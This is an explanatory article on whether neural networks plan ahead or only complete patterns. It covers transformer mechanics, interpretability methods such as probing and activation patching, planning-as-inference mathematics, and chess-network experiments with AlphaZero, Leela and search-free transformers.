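# Pattern completion or planning ahead: whether the way a neural network is interpreted matters for its capabilities and safety

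## Completing a pattern and planning ahead: the basic machinery

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers disagree about how to describe what happens inside one. On the pattern-completion view, the network produces whatever usually follows the text so far, without selecting it to bring about anything later. On the planning view, the network represents some possible future, such as the end of a sentence or the solution to a problem, and its present output depends on what that output would lead to. People ask the same question about networks that play games or control robots.

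"Active projection" is not a standard term for this kind of planning, and it invites confusion because "projection" already has other meanings. In the technical literature on language models, a projection is usually a multiplication by a matrix, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word that way throughout *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Guerin (2021), in *Projection*, uses it for a kind of top-down inference in which a system applies a stored model to a new situation. Researchers working on the present question use the terms planning, look-ahead or control, and add "latent" or "implicit" when the planning would take place inside the network rather than in written text. *Axes of planning in LLMs*, a partial literature review on the forum LessWrong, notes that people also mean different things by "planning" when they talk about models.

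### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. During training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This is next-token prediction. By the chain rule of probability, the one-step predictions multiply up to a probability for a whole text:

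$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

For example, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave one of them the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If each word is one token, the probability of the second line is the probability of "His" after the first line, times the probability of "hunger" after the first line and "His", and so on up to "rabbit". This formula holds for any source of text, including a human poet who picks her rhymes first, so we can't use it to infer how the source produced the text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the task a model is trained to do reveals little about how the model does it.

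Most current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. "Forward" here means from input to output, not forward in time. The network starts by looking up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the text. The running sum is the residual stream, and the numbers a layer computes at a position are its activations there.

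A layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and it copies in a mixture of what they hold, according to the weights. The feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. If $x^{l}$ is the residual stream going into a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, the layer does this:

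$$x^{l,\text{mid}}=x^{l}+\text{Attn}(x^{l}),\qquad x^{l+1}=x^{l,\text{mid}}+\text{FFN}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Attention at each position cannot draw on text that comes later, but the activations there can hold information about more than the next token. At the line break after "grab it", the network has to give a high probability to some opening word such as "His". Its activations there can also hold information about how the line might end, which every later position can retrieve through attention. Much of the research on planning in language models tries to find out whether this happens.

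A forward pass produces only a probability distribution over the next token. A separate, simple program picks one token, either at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. This process, called the sampling loop, has no separate store for plans. Only the text and the activations at earlier positions carry over between steps, and the text and the weights fully determine those activations. The loop also doesn't revise earlier tokens, so once it has added "starving", the rest of the line has to continue from that word.

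### The same line by two routes

The second line of the couplet has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a man has grabbed a carrot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) considers how a model might do both.

The model could improvise, producing likely words ("His", "hunger", "was") without regard to the ending, so that the rhyme affects its choice only when the last word is due. At that point some activations make words that rhyme with "grab it" more likely, others make hungry animals more likely, and both raise the probability of "rabbit". The researchers expected to find this, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

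Alternatively, the model could plan the line's ending in advance. In that case, the activations at the line break already represent candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model writes any of the second line. The words that follow lead up to one of these candidates, so "starving" appears partly because it leads to "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish forward planning from backward planning, which the planning account combines. In forward planning, the early representation of "rabbit" causes the model to produce "rabbit" later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that "rabbit" fits when it arrives. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if it does both, as does *What's the plan?* (2026). This standard is demanding, because a model that selects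 its rhyme at the line break would still fail if it filled the middle of the line with whatever usually comes after "His hunger was".

Improvising and planning can both produce these seven words, so a reader of the poem cannot tell which took place. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that their model planned this couplet, but they had to change its activations to show it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared the two paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed some local rule, and an observer would see the same left turn in each case.

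### What an explicit planner looks like

Some systems are known to plan because engineers built in a separate planning component. Such an explicit planner combines a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, with a way of scoring the predicted outcomes and a search over possible actions. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define a world model by its function, which is to predict how the aspects of the environment that matter for the task may evolve, given the history so far and, optionally, a sequence of candidate actions. It does not have to produce a realistic picture of the environment.

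MuZero is a clear case. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it at the AI company DeepMind to learn board games and 57 Atari video games without knowing their rules. When it is MuZero's turn to move, the following happens:

1. A representation function turns the past observations, such as the Go board, into a vector called the hidden state.
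2. A dynamics function takes the hidden state and a hypothetical move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. This is the world model.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are worth trying from there and how well the game is likely to end.
4. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, applies these functions again and again to build a tree of possible continuations. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.
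5. MuZero picks a real move, with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. The game returns a new position and the process starts over.

Planning requires more than prediction. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a robot's world model can predict the result of a sequence of movements but cannot propose the movements. Used alone, it needs a search procedure to supply candidates, and the paper's standalone planner scores hundreds of them at every control step. When a separate network proposed only sensible candidates, sixteen were enough on the seven tasks the researchers checked. A purely reactive system acts without prediction, mapping each observation directly to an action. Wang and colleagues exclude such systems from their survey unless a predicted outcome influences their actions.

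An explicit planner for couplets would list possible endings, predict a full line for each, and score each line for rhyme and sense before writing the first word, "His". A standard transformer has no separate module for this. If it plans, it must do so in the same layers that handle spelling, grammar and everything else, where no part is labelled by function.

MuZero is also a reason not to distinguish too sharply between pattern completion and planning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search in Atari to a single simulation, so that the moves came from the network's first guess alone, it still played well. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. It may have learned to look ahead within its own layers, or only to choose the kinds of moves that search had favored, and the game score can't distinguish between these explanations.

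### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and tools

"Language model" covers systems that stand in rather different relations to the future, and arguments about planning often slide between them.

A pretrained model has learned only by predicting the next token in existing text. Its predictions don't change the text that follows, so training doesn't reward it for choosing a word that makes a better ending possible. Pretraining can still produce networks that look ahead. When the model makes an error on "rabbit", the correction also reaches the computations at earlier positions, because the later position draws on them through attention. The people who wrote the couplets in the training data also often chose their words for the sake of the rhyme, so a network that can guess the rhyme early has an advantage in predicting the middle of their lines.

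Reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply after pretraining, does take consequences into account. The model produces whole answers, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network trained to recognise desirable behaviour, or from an automatic check, such as whether the two lines rhyme. Training now makes "His" and "hunger" more or less probable depending on how the whole couplet scores. The forward pass and the sampling loop do not change. This training could strengthen an internal plan, but it could equally make the model more likely to use opening words that have tended to turn out well, so the training method alone does not show whether the model is planning ahead or completing a pattern.

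Developers can also place a model in a loop with tools. A program scans the model's output for commands, runs them, adds the results to the text and has the model continue. With a rhyming dictionary, the model might look up rhymes for "grab it", draft several lines and keep the best. The whole system alternates between acting and observing, much as MuZero does, and it can write out its plans in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before an answer. It can do all this even if no single forward pass contains a plan. Researchers can read a written plan, but they need methods that examine activations to study unwritten planning, for which Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term latent planning.

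### Four ways to examine activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For the couplet, researchers could collect activations at the line break from many poems and train a probe to predict the word that will end the next line. If the probe worked on poems it wasn't trained on, that would show that the activations carry information about the ending, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a network doesn't necessarily use all the information a probe can extract.

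Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". After a patch from the Paris run, the network completes the Rome prompt with "France". Researchers can find where in the network the relevant information sits by repeating the swap at every layer, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does in a study of positive and negative tone. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies probes and patching to the same activations in couplets and keeps the results separate. If a probe can decode the coming rhyme at some position much better than elsewhere, the representation there is only "planning-compatible". The position counts as a causally active planning site if patching in an activation from a poem with a different rhyme also redirects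 the original poem towards that rhyme.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. Researchers often find the direction by subtracting the activations under one condition from those under a contrasting one. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers amplified the internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model then brought the bridge into conversations on any topic, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as one of the most direct tests of whether a representation influences behaviour or merely accompanies it. But a strong enough push may produce behaviour the model would never show without it, so a line that shifts towards "habit" under steering is better evidence of what the network can do than of what it normally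 does.

Ablation removes a component or representation, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what the network can no longer do. If researchers delete the early representation of "rabbit" and the line still ends in that word, the rhyme did not depend on that representation alone. Ferrando and colleagues describe two complications. Setting activations to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage reveals little about the part's ordinary role. Other components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, so an unchanged output does not prove that the deleted part had no role.

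## Deciding what the two descriptions predict differently

Someone who says that a language model only predicts the next token may not be disagreeing with someone who says that it plans ahead. The first may be describing how developers trained the model, and the second what happened in its activations between "grab it" and "His". Evidence can decide between the two claims only if they are about the same thing. A claim about a network can concern what developers trained it to do, what it does, or how it computes what it does. Developers trained the model behind the rabbit couplet to predict tokens, and it writes a second line that rhymes. The dispute is only about how it computes that line, since it may improvise, plan or do some mixture of both.

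The division resembles David Marr's scheme for any system that processes information. Marr's computational level is the problem the system solves, his algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses, and his implementation level is the physical machinery. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies this scheme to language models and argues that people who call them pattern-matching engines have named the problem correctly but said almost nothing about the algorithm. Kelly compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's shape. Kelly treats next-token prediction as the problem the system solves, but a trained system can do something that its training never rewarded, so the training objective and the behaviour need separate entries.

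### What a training objective leaves open

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses these levels. He was answering readers who accepted that developers train models further after pretraining, but who saw this as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on prediction. He compares models with people. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so it supplies learning algorithms instead. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most powerful of these algorithms adjusts the brain to predict its next sense data. A child learns addition partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Yet a person doing a sum thinks about steps such as carrying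 the one, not about reproduction or prediction. Alexander concludes that if training by prediction makes a model a mere predictor, it makes people mere predictors too.

He also gives an example from inside a model, on a task that "next-token prediction" literally describes. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line break, which is a token like any other, will fall in a page of text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already has. A separate dimension for every possible count would require 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters, and a single dimension whose value grew with the count would be too imprecise. Training produced a solution between these two that nobody could have deduced from the training objective. The model represents the count on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and it compares the count with the expected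 line length by rotating such curves.

The example supports Alexander's point about levels, but it doesn't show planning. The network compares the length of the existing text with a familiar line width. It doesn't choose a token for the sake of anything later, so this is pattern completion, though an elaborate kind. The same is true of one of Kelly's examples, a circuit of 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. A network can have a complex mechanism without planning. The comparison with people is also weak evidence here, because Alexander himself calls the brain's prediction a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction and allows that differences between the algorithms might be important. Whether a network looks ahead would be such a difference.

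*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. It imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the list could multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that has read "8,633" has to factor it to predict "89". For large primes, factoring is far harder than multiplying. Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. People need no skill to make errors, but predicting which errors a particular person will make takes a detailed model of that person. Someone can spend an hour writing a rap battle that the network has to predict on the fly. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who correctly guesses a character's mistakes and performs them, but isn't as error-prone as the character.

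Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title is about what the trained models are, while its argument is about the task they are trained on. They have a point. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't predict the prime factors of a number when the primes are large, and a network that can't factor will spread its probability over plausible numbers. You can't tell from the best possible score on a task what score a particular network will reach. The argument does show that models needn't stop improving at human level just because humans wrote the training text, since the objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond that point.

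The argument is relevant to planning only when the writer planned. Yudkowsky cites the claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes behind it. Sometimes that process is a poet working towards a rhyme. Factoring 8,633 involves no look-ahead of this kind, so a task can be harder than imitation without requiring a plan.

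A deflationist, who thinks talk of planning adds nothing, can accept all of this. Their best reply is that if the training objective doesn't determine the algorithm, it doesn't favour planning over completion either, so anyone who wants to add planning to the account has to supply evidence. Text that looks planned isn't enough, since a good predictor trained on the writing of people who plan will produce it too. The completion account also explains some failures. Kelly, who rejects it as a full description, credits it with explaining why models favour probable continuations over accurate ones and do worse on rare or counterfactual tasks. Models also do much worse on some reasoning problems when only surface features change. If they worked out consequences afresh, their success should depend less on how familiar a problem looks.

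The deflationary position is strong as long as it remains a claim about evidence. But it is a mistake to infer that a system fits only a lower-level description just because it fits that description. Kelly, following the philosophers Millière and Buckner, calls this the deflationary fallacy. The testable version of the position is that, for a given behaviour, the network's present output doesn't depend on any representation of what comes later, and its choices follow what is frequent in similar text even when something else would work better.

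### Where a predictor and a planner choose alike

The two descriptions don't conflict everywhere, because one way to plan is to use a predictor. Psychologists distinguish habits, direct associations between a situation and a response, from goal-directed actions, which a person or animal selects by forecasting their outcomes. In *Planning as inference* (2012), Botvinick and Toussaint ask how a brain could make that selection. They suppose that it has an internal model which assigns a probability to any sequence of actions, outcomes and rewards. The brain could run this model forward and sample possible futures, much as a tree search does. Or it could assume that reward will arrive and infer which actions make that assumption most plausible. This is the same operation as inferring rain from wet grass, except that the "observation" lies in the future and the planner only assumes it.

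Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the mathematics. At each time step $t$ there is a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and a reward $r$. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, which stands for "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

For this to be a probability, rewards have to be zero or negative. Now condition on every step being optimal. With all actions equally likely beforehand, the probability of a whole course of events $\tau$ becomes

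$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The bracket measures how likely those actions are to lead to that course of events, and the exponential measures how much reward it brings. If actions have fully predictable results, the most probable course of events is the one with the highest total reward, so finding the most probable future is the same calculation as finding the best plan. Neuroscientists still use this formulation. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* draws on it to model how brain circuits plan.

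When some actions are likelier than others beforehand, the result changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that people facing a certain problem choose option A 90 per cent of the time and option B 10 per cent of the time. A succeeds with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. A network that has learned all this and simply continues the text picks A 90 per cent of the time. If it conditions on success, Bayes' rule gives

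$$P(A\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}=0.5,$$

so it picks each option half the time. The popularity of A exactly cancels the advantage of B. A planner that maximises its chance of success picks B every time.

| Way of choosing | Picks A | Picks B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Completion conditioned on success | 50% | 50% | 50% |
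| The same step repeated, starting from 50/50 | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Maximising planner | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Each repetition multiplies the odds in favour of B by nine, so a third repetition would raise the probability of B to almost 99 per cent. Botvinick and Toussaint describe such a loop, in which each round of inference updates the agent's policy and the policy converges on the one that maximises reward. Larger rewards have a similar effect, and Levine recovers ordinary reward maximisation in the limit of infinitely large rewards. A network could therefore fall anywhere on a continuous range from pure completer to pure maximiser.

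We can locate the network on this range by changing the problem and seeing how its choices change, but not by watching it choose once. Suppose we swap the success rates, so that A works 90 per cent of the time. Plain completion still picks A 90 per cent of the time and now succeeds in 82 per cent of cases, even though success plays no part in its choice. Conditioned completion goes from picking A 50 per cent of the time to almost 99 per cent, and the maximiser switches to A entirely. If we instead keep the original success rates and raise A's popularity to 99 per cent, conditioned completion picks A about 92 per cent of the time, while the maximiser stays with B. So a network whose choices respond to consequences isn't doing plain completion, and if they also respond to popularity, it isn't purely maximising either.

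Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show which algorithm the network uses. A network trained on many games marked as wins or losses could learn directly which moves tend to occur in winning games. When asked for a winning move, it would then behave like the conditioned completer without representing any later positions.

Conditioning on success also leads to bad choices when luck plays a part. Suppose one option yields a certain reward of −5, while a gamble yields 0 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. In Levine's construction, the safe option counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, and the gamble with probability slightly above 0.01. Inference therefore selects the gamble, although its average reward is −9.9. Conditioning on a good result amounts to assuming good luck, and Levine has to modify the method to remove this optimism. *The two kinds of free energy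 and the Bayesian revolution* describes a related flaw in simple versions that first pick a goal by how desirable it is and then infer the actions. These versions ignore how achievable the goal is when picking it, so someone who mostly wants a jackpot would mostly buy lottery tickets.

### Treating an output as an action

In the A-and-B example, an option succeeds at the same rate whoever picks it. That assumption can fail when a network has learned from people who knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind paper (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model watches many rounds without being told the location, and learns that the prize is always in the box the expert opens.

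This is a correct prediction about the expert. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens each door with probability one half. If it picks the left door and treats its own choice as evidence, as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being on the left. It would be just as certain of the right if it had picked that door. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

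The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. In the notation of causal inference, $do(a)$ means that something outside the modelled process set the action to $a$, so that the action carries no information about its usual causes. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize. The two calculations are

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1,$$

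$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12.$$

The two descriptions differ only in the final factor. An observer updates its belief about the location after seeing the expert act, but an actor should keep its old belief until it sees what is behind the door. The brain may make a similar correction when it sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, which could be why people can't tickle themselves.

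The error compounds over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each other machine 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the model also counts its own pull as a sign of expert knowledge, it multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall. On a first pull, its belief that machine 3 is the best would rise from 20 to about 33 per cent. The model that made this mistake settled on the best machine in one of three simulated runs of 20 rounds. In another run, it played machine 3 from the third round to the end. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more machines, and was mostly playing the best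 one by the end of all three of its runs.

For a language model, the hidden factor is whatever the writers of the training text knew or intended that the text doesn't show. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, agrees when a customer corrects it to tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a second time. In their analysis, the model has treated its own sentence as evidence about the menu, as if someone who had read the menu had written it. They conclude that the same problem prevents planning by conditioning on a goal from working in general. For example, if most people who made money on an obscure share had inside information, a model conditioned on making money will buy the share without having that information.

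The difference disappears when the model can observe everything that guided the expert, and it is small when the model can infer a lot about the hidden factor from what it observes. Otherwise, more demonstrations don't help. Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme in which the model acts and the expert then shows what the expert would have done in that situation. A fixed collection of text can't supply this feedback. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error because its algorithms treat an action as something the model sets, not as evidence. These results come from mathematics and a small simulation, so they don't establish how often current chat models make this error. Nor do they provide a test for planning, since a purely reactive system could also keep its actions separate from its evidence. But a network that plans needs this distinction to predict correctly what its own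 outputs will lead to.

Some researchers build their account of minds around this difference between observing and acting. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, perceiving and acting are both inference in a single generative model, which predicts what the organism will sense. *Hierarchical Active Inference* explains that the theory has no separate place for value. Preferred outcomes are those with a high prior probability, and choosing means inferring which course of action is most likely given that such outcomes occur. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), the agent supposes that it has achieved its goals and infers what it most probably did. The theory adds to planning as inference because its agent, according to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, weighs how far a course of action would reduce its uncertainty as well as how far it would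 bring about what the agent prefers.

If the two doors had a small window, an active inference agent would look through it before opening a door, as long as looking took little effort. The expert never looks because they already know where the prize is, so a model that imitates the expert has no examples of looking. If the model also treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, it has no reason to look.

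Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning*, use active inference to contrast living organisms with generative AI. They describe the models that AI systems learn as passive. An organism's model must capture and control the sensory consequences of action, because the organism depends on its actions to stay alive, and each intervention also tests the model. They argue that this interaction with the world is essential for genuine understanding. The contrast fits a pretrained network, whose predictions couldn't affect the text it learned from. It fits less well once developers apply reinforcement learning or connect the model to tools. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already fit active inference, except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. "Passive" describes how a network learned and how it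 relates to the world, which doesn't determine whether it plans ahead. A network that learned passively could still represent the end of a line before writing its middle, while a thermostat acts on the world without looking ahead.

### Signs that a network is planning

Evidence that a network represents later content is the easiest to collect, since it takes only a probe. If the probe can't predict a word several tokens ahead, that is only weak evidence against a plan at that point, because the probe may be too simple to find it. A successful prediction doesn't show planning, though. Hanna and Ameisen's example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

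Their own definition therefore depends on what the representation causes. Suppose the model has read $n$ tokens and has an internal representation of some later word or concept $t$. Forward planning requires that this representation cause the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$ so that $t$ is not the next token. Backward planning requires that the representation also cause the model to produce a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning words that prepare for $t$ and that $t$ fits.

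The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between the forward and backward conditions. A model may already represent Austin by the time it reads "Texas". If researchers ablate that representation and the model no longer outputs "Austin" two tokens later, the forward condition holds. The backward condition would hold only if the representation also caused the model to output "is". That is unlikely, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. The model has retrieved a fact early and kept it until it was needed. By contrast, completing "Someone who handles financial records is" requires a choice between "a" and "an", which depends on whether the next word will be "accountant". An early representation of "accountant" could therefore help the model choose "an".

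Backward planning applies the idea of planning as inference to a sentence. The network fixes the ending, then finds words that make it plausible. But a simpler mechanism could produce a similar effect. A representation of "rabbit" might raise the probability of "starving" only because the two words often occur near each other, whether or not "starving" helps the line arrive at "rabbit". A convincing test has to show that when the ending changes, the words leading up to it change to suit the new one. Evidence of planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense is also not yet evidence of search, because their two conditions don't require the network to compare alternatives. A network could meet both with a single target, whereas MuZero evaluates many continuations before it moves.

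The remaining sign is behavioural and comes from the distinction between habits and goals. *Goal-directed decision making as probabilistic inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) describes two systems. The habit system links situations directly to responses that have brought reward before, while the goal-directed system chooses an action by predicting what it will lead to. If the situation looks the same but an action now leads somewhere else, a stored habit should persist until new experience changes it, while a system that uses a model of outcomes can change its choice as soon as the model changes. Swapping the success rates of A and B tested for this difference.

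Such a test needs care with language models, because their training text shows many people adapting to many circumstances. A model asked for a second line that doesn't rhyme with "grab it" may comply because its training text included many similar requests and what usually follows them. The test must use a change for which familiar text offers no ready response, ideally one where the common continuation differs from the successful one. Even then, a change in the output shows only that the new goal affected the network's computation somewhere, perhaps no earlier than the last word. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether the network also used the goal to choose the words before it.

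## Testing for planning in networks that play games

Much of the clearest evidence about planning inside neural networks comes from games, because planning is easier to test there. A couplet could end in many acceptable ways, so nobody can say which plan was right, but a chess puzzle usually has one winning sequence of moves, which a chess program can calculate. Researchers can then look for that sequence in a network's activations and see how interfering with it affects the next move. They can also measure how well the network plays and build positions where the natural-looking move loses.

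### How AlphaZero and MuZero join a network to search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, combines a network with the same kind of tree search as MuZero. The network's policy output assigns a probability to every legal move, and its value output estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero differs from MuZero mainly in using the rules of the game, rather than a learned dynamics function, to work out the position after each move. Leela Chess Zero, an openly available engine, follows AlphaZero's design. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), Leela's search gives more visits to moves with a high initial probability or good predicted results, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

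The search also trains the network. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$ and $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy output gave it, training reduces the loss

$$L=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),\qquad \pi(a)=\frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}.$$

Suppose the policy output gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spends 300 of its 400 simulations on that move. Training then moves the probability towards 75 per cent. The value output learns from the final result of the game. Over millions of positions, the network learns to produce in one pass an answer that originally took hundreds of evaluations. AlphaZero as a whole plans by any reasonable definition. The open question is what its network does when it runs without the search.

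### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. "Amortized" means that the computation for planning happens during training instead of at each move. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong search-based engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 bands each estimate fell into. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value, without generating the positions that would follow.

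The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles with every move correct. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs. On the rating scale they used, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent.

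| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output | Tries each legal move once | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output | Tries each legal move once | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, complete | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
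| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search raises the rating of AlphaZero's policy output by almost 700 points and Leela's by more than 550. Comparisons between families of programs are less reliable, because the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive. The transformer is rated 412 points below the engine it learned from.

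The network's failures are more informative than its rating, but some have nothing to do with planning. It can't detect that it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw, because its input leaves out the earlier moves. It can also be slow to finish won games. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but played the first move of a checkmate in five. It might then have switched to another winning line on the next turn, since it keeps no record of the line it was following. But Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so the training didn't favour the shorter one. They worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked completely winning, so Stockfish contributed slightly to the ratings.

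The tactical mistakes are harder to excuse. Chess masters who analysed the games attributed most of the network's losses against other programs to a single blunder in each game. In one game the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost a piece to the reply g4, which a short calculation would have revealed. The smallest network's rating against programs also fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Apart from some details of castling, the pieces move as usual in this variant, so a player who calculates consequences should be affected less than one who relies on familiar arrangements. Ruoss and colleagues tested only the smallest network on this variant, so their results don't show whether the largest network's rating would fall as far.

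### Future moves inside the Leela network

These results do not show how a network without search finds its moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's policy network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token. Each square has its own activations, so researchers can examine what the network stores at each one.

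Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely. Starting from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they discarded any in which a much weaker network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

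Activation patching required a second version of each position. The researchers added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, so that the winning move no longer worked but the weaker network's output barely changed. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered version.

In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most. In the late layers, the destination of the first move mattered most, because the network reads off its answer from there. In the layers between, the destination of the third move became unusually important. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55. In the example,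 Leela's choice of the knight move depends on what it stores at h4, a square to which no piece has moved yet.

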